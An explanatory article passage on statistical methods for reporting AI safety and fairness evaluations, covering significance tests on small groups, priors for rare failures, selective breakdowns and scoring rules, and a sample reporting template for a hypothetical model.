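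The researchers also examined an older measure that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. No single threshold on this measure matched the test's results. It would also be a bad choice for model B because it would shrink the 19-point gap between the groups to 1.9 points.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. When 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, for the test to detect a disadvantage. When 30% are unfavourable, six unfavourable decisions in a group of ten are enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range of group sizes where no disparity could be significant the "no-power zone".

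Safety tests have the opposite problem, because unfavourable results are rare. At an overall failure rate of 2%, a group would need about 1,500 prompts to reach 30 failures, so the procedure would nearly always use the Bayesian method. With the default prior, a single failure in a group of ten prompts would count as a violation. But at a 2% failure rate, 18% of such groups would have at least one failure by chance. A single failure is enough because the default prior makes a 50% failure rate as plausible as a 1% rate. Ferrara and colleagues allow a prior based on earlier results, and a safety tester should use one.

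The procedure also tests one group at a time. The race, age and sex categories in COMPAS allow up to 83 groups, counting single attributes and combinations, so about four would look unfair by chance even if none were. Like any significance test, the procedure will flag trivial differences in very large groups, although Ferrara and colleagues present the significance level as a replacement for an arbitrary threshold.

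### Choosing the breakdown

A detailed breakdown gives both a developer and its critics more results to choose from. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of 112 cells, with 100 prompts per cell. By chance, the best cell will almost certainly have no more than one failure, and the worst will probably have at least 11. The developer could truthfully advertise a 99% safety rate on fraud in Korean, and a critic could truthfully report an 11% failure rate on self-harm prompts in Arabic, even though the model's true failure rate is 5% in both cells.

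Ferrara and colleagues warn that fairness auditors can pick whichever metric suits their aims, and urge them to report every metric they tested. Evaluators have just as much freedom in choosing a scoring rule. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of whether a model could do AI research. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

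A developer can limit such choices by publishing its list of groups, cut-offs and scoring rules before the test, and the counts for every cell afterwards. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, it can still release the scores, topic and language for each prompt so that others can calculate their own breakdowns.

### What to publish

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It describes a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. It also cautions that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, this means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

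Under the wellbeing guidance, researchers should measure both harmful answers and over-refusal, include cases of different severity so that they can report results for each level, and release enough information for others to repeat the test. A report on the whole distribution would do all of this, but would differ mainly in how it treats repeated answers. Anthropic suggests running several attempts and averaging the scores to reduce variation between runs. To tell model A from model B, the tester also needs to keep the results for each prompt. Reporting results by the severity of the cases isn't enough either, because a model can give a very harmful answer to a fairly mild request.

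*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes asking what a safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. In Batalis's example, a model's ability to spot errors that testers added to published laboratory protocols isn't direct evidence that it could help someone fix a failed experiment. Test conditions also affect which claims a result supports. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. Its scores therefore compare what a motivated user could obtain from each, which may differ from how the models would behave on their own.

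Here is a short template, filled in for model B. The details of the judge and the over-refusal test are invented as well.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 independently written prompts, five answers each, temperature 1, no extra safeguards |
| Average failure rate | 2.0% (95% interval 1.2% to 2.8%, calculated over prompts) |
| Spread over prompts | No failures on 975 prompts, one on 5, four or five on 20 |
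| Worst 5% of prompts | 38% average failure rate in a second set of answers |
| Groups chosen in advance | Smaller group: 19% of answers on 100 prompts (12% to 27%). Everyone else: 0.1% on 900 prompts |
| Other groups examined | None |
| Judge | Experts reread all 100 flagged answers and confirmed them, and found no harm in 500 of the 4,900 others |
| Over-refusal | 3% of 500 harmless prompts |
| Change from model A | 20 prompts much worse, all from the smaller group; 980 slightly better |
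| Not covered | Long conversations, deliberate attacks, languages other than English |

The rule of three gives the limits for two of these entries. None of the 900 prompts from the larger group failed repeatedly, so up to about 0.3% of such prompts could still be as bad as the 20 in the smaller group. Based on the experts' sample of 500, up to 0.6% of the unflagged answers could be harmful, or about 29 missed failures. That many would raise the average failure rate from 2.0% to about 2.6%.
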